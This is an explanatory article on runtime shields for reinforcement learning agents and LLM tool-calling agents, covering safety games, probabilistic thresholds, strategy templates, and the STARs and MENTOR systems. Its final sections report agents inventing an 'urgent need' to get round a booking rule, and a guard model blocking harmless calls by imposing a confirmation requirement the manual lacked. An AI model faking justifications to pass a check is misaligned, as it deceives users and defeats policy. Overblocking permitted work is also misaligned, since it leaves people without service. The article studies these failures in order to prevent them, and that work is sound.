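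Leaving a real danger out of the model is worse than including one that doesn't exist. Suppose the model omits the ice on cell 3. The computed winning region will then include cell 3, and the shield will let the agent walk into danger. If the model instead shows ice on cell 2 where there is none, the shield will block a harmless step from cell 1, but the agent stays safe. Carr and colleagues state as a theorem that, for rules about avoiding bad states, the model may contain transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that can, and that the probabilities don't matter. A developer who is unsure whether something can happen should therefore include it in the model and accept some needless blocking.

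Often nobody has a trustworthy model of the environment. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) instead builds the shield from data, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. It works backwards from the safety requirement using cautious estimates, and uses separate data to enlarge the set of safe states and to certify it.

*Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) doesn't use a model. The developer lists the unsafe actions for each kind of state, and the shield blocks them. This avoids the computation, but the developer has to foresee the dangers that the computation would have found. For the icy row, the developer would have to notice that "right" in cell 2 is dangerous even though nothing bad happens in cell 3 until the agent slides. That is easy with five cells, but few people would have arrived at 93 litres for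 the water tank without doing the arithmetic.

### Too many states

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to its size, which grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. Politowicz and colleagues consider this a serious limit on the method. According to the overview article, the best approaches can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's library is more limited because it lists every state explicitly, and they describe it as suitable only for small state spaces.

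The usual remedy is to leave whatever doesn't affect safety out of the shield's model. A shield that keeps a delivery drone from hitting buildings needs the drone's position and the wind, but not the package's destination. The learning agent can still use all the information, since only the shield uses the smaller model.

Another remedy is to compute the answer online, for the current situation only. Jin and colleagues' shield checks the states that the agent could reach in the next $N$ steps. This check alone wouldn't guarantee safety, because the danger might lie just beyond those steps. They therefore assume that the developer already has a fallback controller that can keep the agent safe if it starts from certain states, and their shield checks that the agent never leaves those states. This reduces the computation at each step, but somebody still has to build the fallback controller.

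### When the agent can't see the whole state

The number of states becomes a much bigger problem when the agent can't observe everything. Suppose the agent in the icy row knows only that it is in cell 1 or cell 2. A step right would be safe from cell 1 but not from cell 2, so the shield has to block it. In general, the shield tracks the set of all states the agent might be in, called the belief support, and allows an action only if it is safe from every one of them. New observations can narrow the set.

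The winning region now consists of sets of states instead of single states. Five cells have 31 non-empty subsets, and each additional cell roughly doubles that number. In their 2023 experiments, Carr and colleagues computed each shield within a few minutes, but their tasks were small.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce the problem by splitting the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid. They compute a separate shield for each part, and the agent may take an action only if every shield allows it. Each part also includes the cells just across its border, so that its shield is computed with the dangers there included. The guarantee holds only if the parts together cover every state.

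| Task | States in the full model | Single shield | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 6 by 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze, 16 by 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze, 20 by 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Interception, largest version | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

Splitting the model isn't worthwhile for the smallest maze, but it makes the larger tasks feasible. The table also shows that difficulty depends heavily on what the agent can observe. Computing the single shield timed out on a maze with 401 states but took 1,861 seconds on one of the smaller interception tasks, which has 9,690 states. In the maze, the agent learns only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else, so it often has many possible positions to consider.

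### Blocking too much

A shield that prepares for the worst case treats a one-in-a-million accident like a near certainty. A drone that must rule out every possible collision may not be able to take off at all. Probabilistic shields relax this by allowing actions whose risk stays below a threshold $\delta$. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\;p_{h-1}(s'),$$

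where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to $s'$, and $p_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ within the remaining $h-1$ steps that any policy could achieve. The horizon $h$ is often finite, for example the length of a drone's mission, because even a tiny risk at every step adds up to near certainty over an unlimited time.

Suppose any action on cell 3 slides the agent off the cliff with probability 0.1 and otherwise works normally. The safest policy on cell 3 is to step left and never come back, so the risk of stepping right from cell 2 is 0.1. A shield with $\delta=0.05$ blocks the step, and one with $\delta=0.1$ allows it.

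But the calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, and nothing forces it to. With $\delta=0.1$, the agent may keep returning to the ice, and the shield will allow it every time. After ten visits, the probability that it has fallen is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The threshold therefore limits the risk of each decision, not the risk of the whole run. The overview article acknowledges this problem but still favors such shields over ones that keep a budget for the whole run, because budgets are hard to compute and can block an action because of risks the agent has already survived.

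In an experiment from the same article, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the delivery drone off course in each cell. The shields limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%.

- With no shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap with a relatively high risk of collision.
- With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. These agents learned faster and earned more than the others.
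- With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around the building and ended up with a lower reward.

As expected, stricter thresholds led to fewer violations. Pranger and Könighofer found something similar in an environment with a slippery path beside lava, where thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept violations low during training. The unshielded agent kept slipping into the lava throughout training, even though it reached a reasonable reward.

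### No safe action left

An agent that starts in the winning region of a correct model always has a safe action, because computing the region removes every state without one. An agent can run out of safe actions if it starts outside that region, if the model is wrong, or if a chance event moves it to a state where every action exceeds the threshold.

The shield then needs a fallback. It can take a fixed action such as braking or landing, or allow only the least risky actions, as Pranger and Könighofer's library does. An agent on cell 3 would have to step left, which carries a 10% risk, because stepping right leads straight off the cliff. The fallback is meant to limit the damage, and the original guarantee doesn't cover it.

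Even a perfectly safe fallback can cause trouble if the agent never gets past it. Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a grid and then placed obstacles across the route it had learned. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. A shield that replaced every risky move with "stop" prevented the collision, but the agent then stood still forever, because it kept proposing the same move and the shield kept blocking it. (Language model agents can stall in a similar way after a block.)

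Their predictive shield looks for a better alternative when the agent's learned policy isn't verifiably safe for the next $N$ steps. It copies the policy's estimates of the value of each nearby action, simulates what would happen if the agent continued with the shield in place, updates the copied estimates accordingly, and picks an action from them. A final check ensures that the action is safe, so a bad prediction can delay the agent but can't cause a collision.

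With $N=0$ the agent still went around in a loop. With $N=1$ it found a way around the obstacles, and its paths were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible. Each step took 1.15 seconds to compute with $N=1$ and 1.76 seconds with $N=2$. An agent retrained on the new map took 0.72 seconds per step and found the shortest path, but it needed more training to do so.

In another test, a closed gate opened at the third step. The plain "stop" shield did best because the agent waited and then went through, but a detour would have been faster if the gate had stayed closed for longer. The predictive shield came within about 6% of the best path, while the retrained agent's paths were 35% too long. The grids were tiny, and the method doesn't guarantee a good path around moving obstacles. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than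 half of the larger grid.

### Keeping a goal within reach

The predictive shield vetoes actions and also picks an action that is likely to lead somewhere useful. An ordinary shield can help with obligations to a lesser extent, by blocking actions that would make the goal unreachable. For example, it can stop a drone from draining its battery before it arrives. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach, using the winning region to block exactly those actions after which no strategy could guarantee satisfying the whole specification.

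Carr and colleagues proved that the agent will then reach the goal with probability one if it keeps trying every allowed action in the states it keeps returning to, but the proof sets no limit on how long this may take. In their pursuit task, an agent acting at random reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and in only 8% with one. To get the agent to the goal sooner, the developer has to compute which allowed actions make progress. Strategy templates record these actions alongside the forbidden ones.

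## Building guidance from the same rules

A shield that only blocks unsafe actions would let a drone hover for its whole mission. To steer the drone, the shield also needs a basis for choosing among safe actions.

### Earlier shields that steered

Quantitative shields, which researchers began building in 2019, use costs for this. A learned controller issues a command, and the shield keeps or changes it so as to minimise, on average over a long run,

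$$\lambda\cdot(\text{cost of interfering})+(1-\lambda)\cdot(\text{cost of the resulting behaviour}).$$

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) uses the example of a controller that sets all the traffic lights in a city to keep the total waiting time low. The simplest interference cost is 1 for every command the shield changes and 0 for every command it keeps. In ordinary traffic the controller does well, so changing its commands wouldn't reduce waiting enough to justify the interference cost. When traffic is unusually dense in one direction, a change may reduce waiting enough to justify it. A developer who trusts the controller can set $\lambda$ high, and the shield will then rarely interfere. Such a shield can also help meet an obligation. If a faulty controller leaves one road on red, the queue there can grow until the added waiting outweighs the interference cost and the shield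 changes the light.

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, steered robots away from situations in which a shield would force an emergency stop. The shield repeatedly checked, during each action, whether the robot could still stop without hitting anything, and stopped it if the check failed. This prevented collisions, but sudden braking is uncomfortable for people nearby and hard on the machine. Thumm and colleagues therefore added a check before each action. The software computes the path of the whole action followed by an emergency stop. If that path crosses any place an obstacle could have reached by then, the software replaces the action with either a random one that passes the check or one that takes the robot as far as it can safely go towards its original target.

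They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target near a moving person. With the shield alone, the emergency controller intervened at 2.5% of the learner's steps. Either kind of substitution cut this to around 0.25%, with little or no loss in performance. In simulated navigation tasks, random substitutes helped less because the software often couldn't find one that passed the check. A penalty for emergency stops was hard to tune. In one of these tasks, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on the number of stops, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid stops but do worse at its task.

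These methods choose a substitute because it carries a small penalty, is close to the original or is unlikely to end in an emergency stop. None of these criteria ensures that the agent will ever meet an obligation. The shield in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) also picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, and the paper describes choosing the best substitute as an open problem.

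### Strategy templates

A developer can instead derive the preference from the rules by solving a game like the safety game but with obligations included. The usual solution is a single strategy, which fixes what the agent should do in every situation. This is a poor basis for a shield because many other strategies would also satisfy the rules, and the shield would override the agent whenever it followed one of them.

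For safety properties, a shield can allow every good strategy by forbidding exactly the actions that could leave the winning region. No list of forbidden actions can do this for obligations. For example, an agent that must keep returning to its charger may put off the next visit any finite number of times. Forbidding the delay would rule out some good strategies, while always allowing it would let the agent never return.

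Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, dealt with this by putting marks on actions that constrain the run as a whole. A strategy template has three parts, $\Gamma=(S,D,\mathcal{H})$:

| Part | Name in the literature | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Unsafe actions | Never take them |
| $D$ | Co-live actions | Take each one only finitely many times, so that it eventually stops |
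| $\mathcal{H}$ | Live groups, each a set of actions | If it keeps returning to states where a group's actions are available, keep taking some action from that group |

Each mark belongs to an action in a particular state. The same move may be unsafe in one place and required in another.

For example, the icy row from the previous section has ice in cell 3 and a cliff in cell 4. If we add a charger in cell 0 and a rule that the agent must visit it again and again, the winning region is still cells 0, 1 and 2, and the template marks "right" in cell 2 as unsafe.

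The algorithm then works outwards from the charger. Moving left from cell 1 leads to the charger, so "left" in cell 1 becomes a live group with a single member. Cell 2 doesn't need a live group, because "left" is the only move the agent still has there. Without the live group in cell 1, the agent could safely go back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever and never charge the battery. The live group still allows any number of these trips, as long as the agent eventually charges.

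Suppose a third rule requires the agent to eventually leave cell 2 for good. The template then marks "right" in cell 1 as co-live, which means the agent may take that step a few more times but must eventually stop.

In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than computing a single strategy with the standard algorithms. Templates for separate rules can be combined, so a developer can add a rule without starting again. If a motor fails and one action becomes unavailable, the agent can often take another from the same live group. Sometimes the marks conflict, for example when one rule forbids the only action another requires, and the developer then has to recompute. When the method combines several rules, it can also miss solutions that exist, but it found the whole winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games that Anand and colleagues tried.

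### From marks to probabilities

A template describes what the agent must do in the long run, but a shield has to act at every step. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues connected the two with counters. STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields) work on policies that give each action a probability, and they change these probabilities before the agent draws its action.

Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the trained policy gives to action $a$ in the current state. The shield first computes a score for each action:

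$$\mu''(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a)-\gamma\,c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a)+\gamma\,c_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to a live group } H,\\ \mu(a) & \text{if } a \text{ has no mark.}\end{cases}$$

The counter $c_a$ is the number of times the agent has taken the co-live action $a$ in this state, and it never decreases. The counter $c_H$ is the number of times the agent has been in one of the group's states since it last took any action from the group. The enforcement strength $\gamma$ determines how much each count matters.

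The scores no longer add up to 1, so the shield normalises them by setting negative scores to zero and dividing the rest by their sum. It then sets every probability at or below a small threshold $\theta$ to zero and normalises again. The agent draws its action from the resulting distribution.

Suppose a drone has three actions in some state. Its policy flies through a dangerous gap with probability 0.5, hovers with probability 0.4 and flies to the charger with probability 0.1. The template marks the gap as unsafe and the charger as required, and it leaves hovering unmarked. With $\gamma=0.2$ and $\theta=0.05$, the probabilities develop as follows while the drone keeps hovering:

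| Counter | Score for hovering | Score for the charger | Probability of hovering | Probability of the charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 37 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 0.051 | 0.949 |
| 38 | 0.4 | 7.7 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the gap is zero throughout. At a count of 38, hovering would have a probability of $0.4/8.1$, or about 0.049. This is below the threshold, so the shield removes hovering and the drone has to fly to the charger.

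The drone will almost never get that far. If it returns to this state with the same original probabilities each time, the chance that it still hasn't chosen the charger after five visits is about 2%. With a plain veto that only removed the gap, the probability of choosing the charger would stay at 0.2 on every visit, and the chance would be about 33%. The veto also wouldn't limit how long the drone can hover.

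The threshold provides that limit. Without it, the probability of the charger would come ever closer to 1, but hovering would always remain possible. For templates that contain only live groups, Anand and colleagues proved that no counter ever exceeds

$$\max\left(1,\frac{1/\theta-1}{\gamma}\right),$$

which is 95 for these settings, whatever probabilities the policy starts with.

Co-live actions work the opposite way, losing score each time the agent takes them. If hovering in this state were co-live, its score would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 after one use and to 0 after two. In general, an agent can take a co-live action at most about $1/\gamma$ times, or five times when $\gamma=0.2$.

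A developer can change $\gamma$ while the agent is running. A low value lets a drone with a full battery continue its deliveries, and a high value sends it to the charger quickly when the battery runs low. According to Anand and colleagues, the quantitative shields of 2019 also blended a trained policy with an obligation, but they fixed the strength in advance and couldn't adapt to new rules.

### What the theorems guarantee

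The main theorem states that an agent under such a shield satisfies the whole specification, obligations included. It has three conditions.

1. The developer must know the transition graph, meaning which states each action can lead to. The probabilities, the rewards and the inner workings of the policy don't matter.
2. The run must start inside the winning region.
3. The policy must give every action some probability. If it put all its probability on an unsafe action, removing that action would leave nothing to choose from. A developer can fix such a policy by adding a small amount to every action first.

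The strength of the guarantee depends on how the developer built the template. If the game treats the environment as an opponent, every possible run satisfies the rules. If it treats the environment as random, the agent satisfies them with probability 1, though a run of endless bad luck could in principle still violate them.

The proof follows from the counters. Unsafe actions have probability zero, and a co-live action's probability reaches zero after enough uses. If the agent kept returning to a live group's states without taking any of the group's actions, the counter would rise until the probability of every other action fell below the threshold. The agent would then have to take an action from the group.

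Anand and colleagues also proved that a developer can limit how much the shield changes the agent's behavior. For any length and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the developer can choose $\gamma$ and $\theta$ so that the probability of each opening stretch of that length falls by less than $\varepsilon$, provided that the agent could still satisfy the rules from there. This can't hold for stretches that already break a rule, because the shield rules those out completely. When the template contains only live groups, the developer can also make the average change to the action probabilities over an endless run as small as desired.

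The results on reward also require the winning region to include every state. Under that condition, suitable settings keep the discounted return within $\varepsilon$ of the policy's return without the shield. When the winning region is smaller, the developer can use a pre-shield to keep the agent inside it during training, and Anand and colleagues suggest the one that Alshiekh and colleagues built.

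When the objective is the average reward over an endless run, the environment must also let the agent alternate forever between earning reward and meeting its obligations. A robot that must go through a one-way door to reach its goal can't come back to collect more reward, so no setting of $\gamma$ would help. For a rule such as visiting the charger repeatedly, it is enough that the agent can get from any state to any other.

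In such an environment, though, a policy that gives every action some probability will meet the obligation with probability 1 even without a shield, because it eventually reaches every state. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the required visits may be extremely rare. In these cases, the shield can make them more frequent. If the agent can meet the obligation against any opponent, the developer can choose settings that guarantee visits at any rate up to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states.

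The theorem on reward calls for gentle settings, while the theorem on frequency calls for strong ones. If the developer reduced $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.002 to stay closer to the original policy, the charger would become certain only at a count of 3,750 instead of 38. Both settings satisfy a rule that only requires the drone to charge "eventually". A developer who needs it to charge within an hour has to write the deadline into the rule or choose $\gamma$ with the deadline in mind.

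### Steering in practice

Anand and colleagues tested the trade-off in FactoryBot, a simulated robot on a square grid with random walls. They generated 383 grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide, and trained the robot on each one to collect as much reward as possible. They then required the robot to keep visiting a target region, which it had never been trained to do. The reward was close to the target region in 194 grids and far from it in 189. Each test ran for 100,000 steps from a random starting point.

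As $\gamma$ rose, the robot visited the target more often and earned less reward. Both effects were stronger when the reward was far from the target, because each visit then took the robot away from the reward for longer.

For comparison, Anand and colleagues also spread some probability over all of the robot's actions, so that it would reach the target more often by chance. At similar levels of reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often. The randomised robot's visit rate stayed very low however much reward it gave up, because it scattered its extra steps across the grid. This shows that the marks carry useful information about direction, but random wandering is a weak baseline. They couldn't compare STARs with the 2019 method because its software wasn't publicly available.

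Another test used Overcooked-AI, where two simulated cooks share a kitchen, to measure how large an environment the method can handle. The added obligation was to keep producing soups that met extra recipe requirements. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing the shield took up to about an hour, but the developer has to do this only once, before the agent starts.

The most informative test for comparing steering with blocking used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with directional thrusters. Anand and colleagues trained it to touch down safely anywhere, then had it land on a pad placed at random. They ran 200 landings with each kind of shield.

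| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety rules only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield stopped the craft from leaving the area or landing off the pad. It tripled the success rate but made successful landings slower, as expected, because it rules out wrong moves without suggesting right ones. STARs kept the craft in the area and also raised the probability of moves towards the pad, which made landings more frequent and faster.

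None of the theorems apply to the lander, because its real state has eight continuous dimensions and the shield had no accurate model of it. The shield used a 60-by-60 grid of positions and assumed that each thruster command moved the craft by one cell, which ignores its speed and tilt. The craft still failed to land on the pad in 13% of runs. A crude model like this can be useful for an obligation, since a push in roughly the right direction helps and the craft gets another push at the next step. It would be a much worse basis for a safety property, where a single wrong prediction can cause a crash.

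### Why this guidance is binding

STARs combine guidance with a veto. They give every unsafe action probability zero, just as a pre-shield would, and steer only among the actions that are left. Their advantage over a shield that only blocks therefore doesn't show that guidance can replace a veto.

Suppose the template in the drone example didn't mark the dangerous gap. The gap would keep its score of 0.5 while the counter kept raising the charger's score. On its first visit, the drone would fly into the gap with probability 0.5. The steering would make the charger more likely with every visit, as designed, but the drone would still fly into the gap before ever choosing the charger about 73% of the time.

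The steering is also binding, because the shield edits the probabilities from which the agent draws its action. When the counter reaches 38, the drone flies to the charger because no other action is left. The theorems about STARs therefore don't extend to advice such as an instructor model's note, which also points the agent to a compliant action before it has chosen one but leaves it able to decline.

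They don't, because the proof requires certain probabilities to be exactly zero. Suppose the drone receives the same guidance as a message and follows it on 99% of its visits. On the rest, it goes back to its original policy, which flies into the gap half the time. The risk is 0.5% per visit, or about 39% over 100 visits. Better advice can't remove this risk, because the drone flies into the gap only when it ignores the advice. *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, where STARs originated, describes early work on extending the approach to language model agents that use tools. Whether the guarantee carries over depends on whether the shield can still edit or block the agent's choice.

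Making guidance advisory weakens obligations less than safety properties, because a drone that misses a chance to charge usually gets another, while a drone that crashes can't try again. If the drone keeps returning to the same state and has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of following the advice each time, it will eventually fly to the charger with probability 1. So a developer who can block actions but can't edit probabilities might enforce the unsafe marks with a veto and pass on the live groups as advice. The agent would stay safe however it responded, and would probably meet its obligations given enough time, though it might not within 30 steps.

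## Applying shields and guidance to tool calls

Language model agents are harder to shield than drones, partly because an agent's state is a growing text and the arguments of its tool calls can be any string. The rules it must follow are also often written in prose, for example in a company manual. The model writes each call token by token, so a shield can step in before, during or after the call is written.

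### Three earlier designs

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives developers a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger (such as a bank transfer), a condition (such as the recipient not being a family member) and a response, which can end the run, ask the user, carry out a fixed action or make the model reconsider its plan. The conditions are ordinary program functions, so they can test any argument. For example, one rule lets a household robot pour water only onto objects on a list, such as houseplants. In simulated household tasks, the rules prevented every dangerous outcome in ten categories of hazard, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

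Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, checks a tool call while the model is generating it. It turns the rules and the record of past calls into a logical formula, and a solver determines whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call. It can then back up and have the model rewrite only the call if the model is open-weight, because its token probabilities are accessible, but with a closed model it has to send the whole prompt again. These two vetoes can be equally strict and still differ in how much they hinder the agent. In tests on Qwen3-8B, both followed the rules in every task, but the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks with backtracking and 36.5% with re-prompting.

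In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) reduce the state to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. They record the agent's runs, count how often each combination of answers follows another, and use the counts to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe. This estimate is for the agent as it usually behaves, whereas the probabilistic shields described earlier calculate the risk for an agent that acts as safely as possible from now on.

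When the estimate falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either ends the run or adds a warning to the model's prompt and lets the agent continue. The ProbGuard researchers compared these responses on household tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| End the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| End the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
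| End the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning did better on both measures than ending the run at a threshold of 0.5. But only ending the run brought the unsafe rate close to zero, and doing so left most tasks unfinished. The comparison also puts binding safeguards at a disadvantage, because it doesn't include a veto that blocks one action and lets the agent try another.

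The paper also calculates how many recorded runs would guarantee an accurate estimate. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, but the experiments used 30 per task, so the guarantee doesn't cover these results. More runs wouldn't help if the yes-or-no questions left out something that affects safety.

### Translating a travel manual

MENTOR, the system that applies strategy templates to tool calls, combines a veto with guidance. Anand and colleagues explain it with a user who asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The manual has three rules:

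1. Check the distance before any booking.
2. Don't book a flight for a trip under 500 km.
3. Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

The first step, which a developer does once per manual, is to translate the manual into formal rules using three language model agents. A translator writes the rules, and an evaluator invents sample runs and labels each one as compliant or not. Ordinary code then compares the labels with what the rules imply. Where a label and the rules disagree, the translator revises the rules or contests the label by citing the manual, and an orchestrator settles any remaining disputes. The process repeats until the rules match all the labels or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

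The result for the first two rules, and for the user's request itself, is three formulas in temporal logic, where $x$ and $y$ are the origin and destination:

$$\neg\big(\mathit{train}(x,y)\vee\mathit{flight}(x,y)\big)\;\mathsf{W}\;\mathit{checked}(x,y)$$

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathit{short}(x,y)\rightarrow\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{flight}(x,y)\big)$$

$$\mathsf{F}\big(\mathit{train\_ok}(x,y)\vee\mathit{flight\_ok}(x,y)\big)$$

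The operator $\mathsf{W}$ ("weak until") forbids bookings until the distance check happens, and forever if it never does. The second formula rules out flights on a route once its distance turns out to be short. The third uses $\mathsf{F}$ ("eventually") to require a confirmed booking before the agent finishes, so a failed attempt doesn't count. MENTOR tracks each route separately. Otherwise, checking the distance to Chicago would also allow a booking to Montreal.

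Temporal logic of this kind handles only statements that are true or false, which makes it unsuitable for arguments with unlimited possible values. The business-class rule therefore becomes a separate constraint on the arguments $a$ of a flight booking:

$$a[\mathit{class}]=\text{business}\;\rightarrow\;\mathit{business\_allowed}(h,x,y)$$

The right-hand side is true if the history $h$ shows both an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats. MENTOR checks each proposed call against such constraints. If a call fails, a constraint solver searches for arguments that satisfy the constraints. In this case it finds "economy".

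### The game and the labels

MENTOR then turns the temporal formulas into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. Each state of the game records which requirements remain. The strategy template marks calls as unsafe or as making progress:

| Situation | Some unsafe calls | A call that makes progress |
|---|---|---|
| Distance not checked | Book a train, book a flight, finish | Check the distance |
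| Distance under 500 km | Book a flight, finish | Book a train |
| Distance 500 km or more | Finish | Book a flight |
| Booking confirmed | – | Finish |

Finishing counts as a tool call, and it is unsafe until the booking exists. As described earlier, this turns an obligation into a safety property.

Anand and colleagues define a tool call as safe if there is still a compliant way to complete the run afterward. The water tank's shield met a stricter standard, in which its winning region had to keep the tank safe whatever the environment did. No shield could meet that standard for the booking, since the airline might reject every attempt.

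To follow the game, MENTOR needs facts that often arrive as prose. A separate language model, the labeler, extracts them, and ordinary code does the rest of the checking. Before the first call, the labeler converts the user's request into a structured record, such as "Toronto to Chicago, business class, not urgent". For each tool that returns free text, the specification lists a few possible labels, and the labeler picks one or none. For example, when the distance tool reports 700 km, the labeler picks "500 km or more".

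In Anand and colleagues' example, the agent tries to book a train and then a flight, and MENTOR blocks both because the agent hasn't checked the distance. The agent checks it and then requests a business-class flight. The template allows this call, since booking a flight makes progress, but the argument constraint blocks it. The agent then books economy and can finish.

### The prompt shield and the token shield

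The prompt shield, one of MENTOR's two ways of delivering verdicts, uses text. With each block, it sends the agent the broken rule and a suggested call. After the first blocked booking, for example, it suggests checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago. When it allows a call but the task is unfinished, it sends a reminder of what remains and suggests a call that would make progress. The agent can ignore the advice, but repeating a blocked call won't get it through. This is close to the arrangement suggested at the end of the last section, in which the veto enforces the unsafe marks and the rest of the template becomes advice.

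The token shield does all this and also changes the probabilities of the tokens as the model writes a call. If $p(\tau\mid c)$ is the probability of the next token $\tau$ given the text so far, $c$, the shield computes

$$\tilde p(\tau\mid c)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \tau \text{ is masked},\\ p(\tau\mid c)+\eta\,b_\tau & \text{if } \tau \text{ is boosted},\\ p(\tau\mid c) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

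and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It masks a token in a tool's name only if every name the token could lead to is unsafe, because names such as "book_train" and "book_flight" start the same way. It boosts tokens that continue a call that makes progress. The counter $b_\tau$ starts at 1 and rises at each step on which the agent doesn't make that call. Anand and colleagues set the strength $\eta$ to 0.5.

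Suppose the agent has checked the distance and the model is about to write the next tool name. Without the shield, the name would start with "check" with probability 0.7, "book" with 0.2 and "done" with 0.1. The shield masks "done" and raises the score of "book" to $0.2+0.5=0.7$, so "check" and "book" become equally likely. If the agent checks the distance again anyway, the counter rises to 2, and the probability of "book" becomes $1.2/1.9$, or about 63%.

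The method adapts the STARs update rule but leaves out the threshold that eventually removes every action that doesn't make progress. The agent could therefore keep checking the distance, although this becomes increasingly unlikely. Masking alone isn't enough to enforce the rules, because the shield constrains each argument separately and the model can still write a forbidden combination of individually acceptable arguments. MENTOR therefore also checks the finished call. Developers have to adapt the token shield to each model's tool-call format, and a mismatch can make the model produce unexpected text.

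### Stalling

Anand and colleagues designed the advice to prevent stalling, in which an agent repeats blocked calls until it runs out of steps. Stalling was the most common failure they found with other safeguards. In one task, the user asked for business class on a 90-minute flight without an urgent reason, so the agent should have booked economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and 5 runs ended with no booking. At least eight of the blocked agents booked a flight, so a veto without advice doesn't always lead to stalling.

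An explanation for a block can help only if it is correct and the agent can act on it. DynaGuard, a guard model that judges each call against a written policy, gives reasons, but they didn't prevent stalling. In one run, it blocked 50 calls in a row from a Gemma 4 agent, including harmless searches for flights. Each time, its reason was that the agent needed the user's confirmation, which the manual didn't require for these calls. The agent had no way to meet this requirement and cycled through the same three calls, even after the test software instructed it to finish. DynaGuard's input included only the calls that had gone through, so it had no record of the earlier blocks.

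Kamath and colleagues also found that DynaGuard could lower an agent's task completion rate. An agent running on Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% of their retail tasks without a safeguard and 9.6% with DynaGuard.

A truthful refusal can also show an agent how to get around a rule. In the business-class task, the booking tool rejected the request with a message that business class required an urgent need. Agents without a shield often then made up an urgent need. MENTOR suggested the same booking in economy class. In the one run where the agent still made up an urgent need, MENTOR blocked the call, because only the user's request can establish urgency. The suggestion made this kind of cheating rarer, but MENTOR still needed the veto to stop it.

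### How much MENTOR helps

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR mainly on MANTRA, a benchmark with four sets of 43 to 57 tasks, each set with its own manual. They report Pass^5, the probability that an agent completes a task correctly in all five attempts. This measure suits office work, where an agent that follows the manual only some of the time isn't much use. The table gives Pass^5 in percent without a shield, with the prompt shield and with the token shield, in that order. The standard errors are about 3 to 8 points.

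| Agent's model | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6 / 21 / 38 | 21 / 9 / 42 | 5 / 18 / 30 | 20 / 36 / 57 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 45 / 64 / 55 | 33 / 77 / 37 | 11 / 26 / 40 | 36 / 57 / 61 |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 60 / 70 / 66 | 53 / 65 / 58 | 21 / 39 / 18 | 52 / 64 / 55 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 51 / 77 / 57 | 23 / 79 / 65 | 16 / 25 / 25 | 34 / 66 / 50 |

Each version of the shield raised the score in 15 of the 16 cases. The prompt shield also helped small commercial models. On the airline tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 mini went from 34% to 61% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 55% to 64%.

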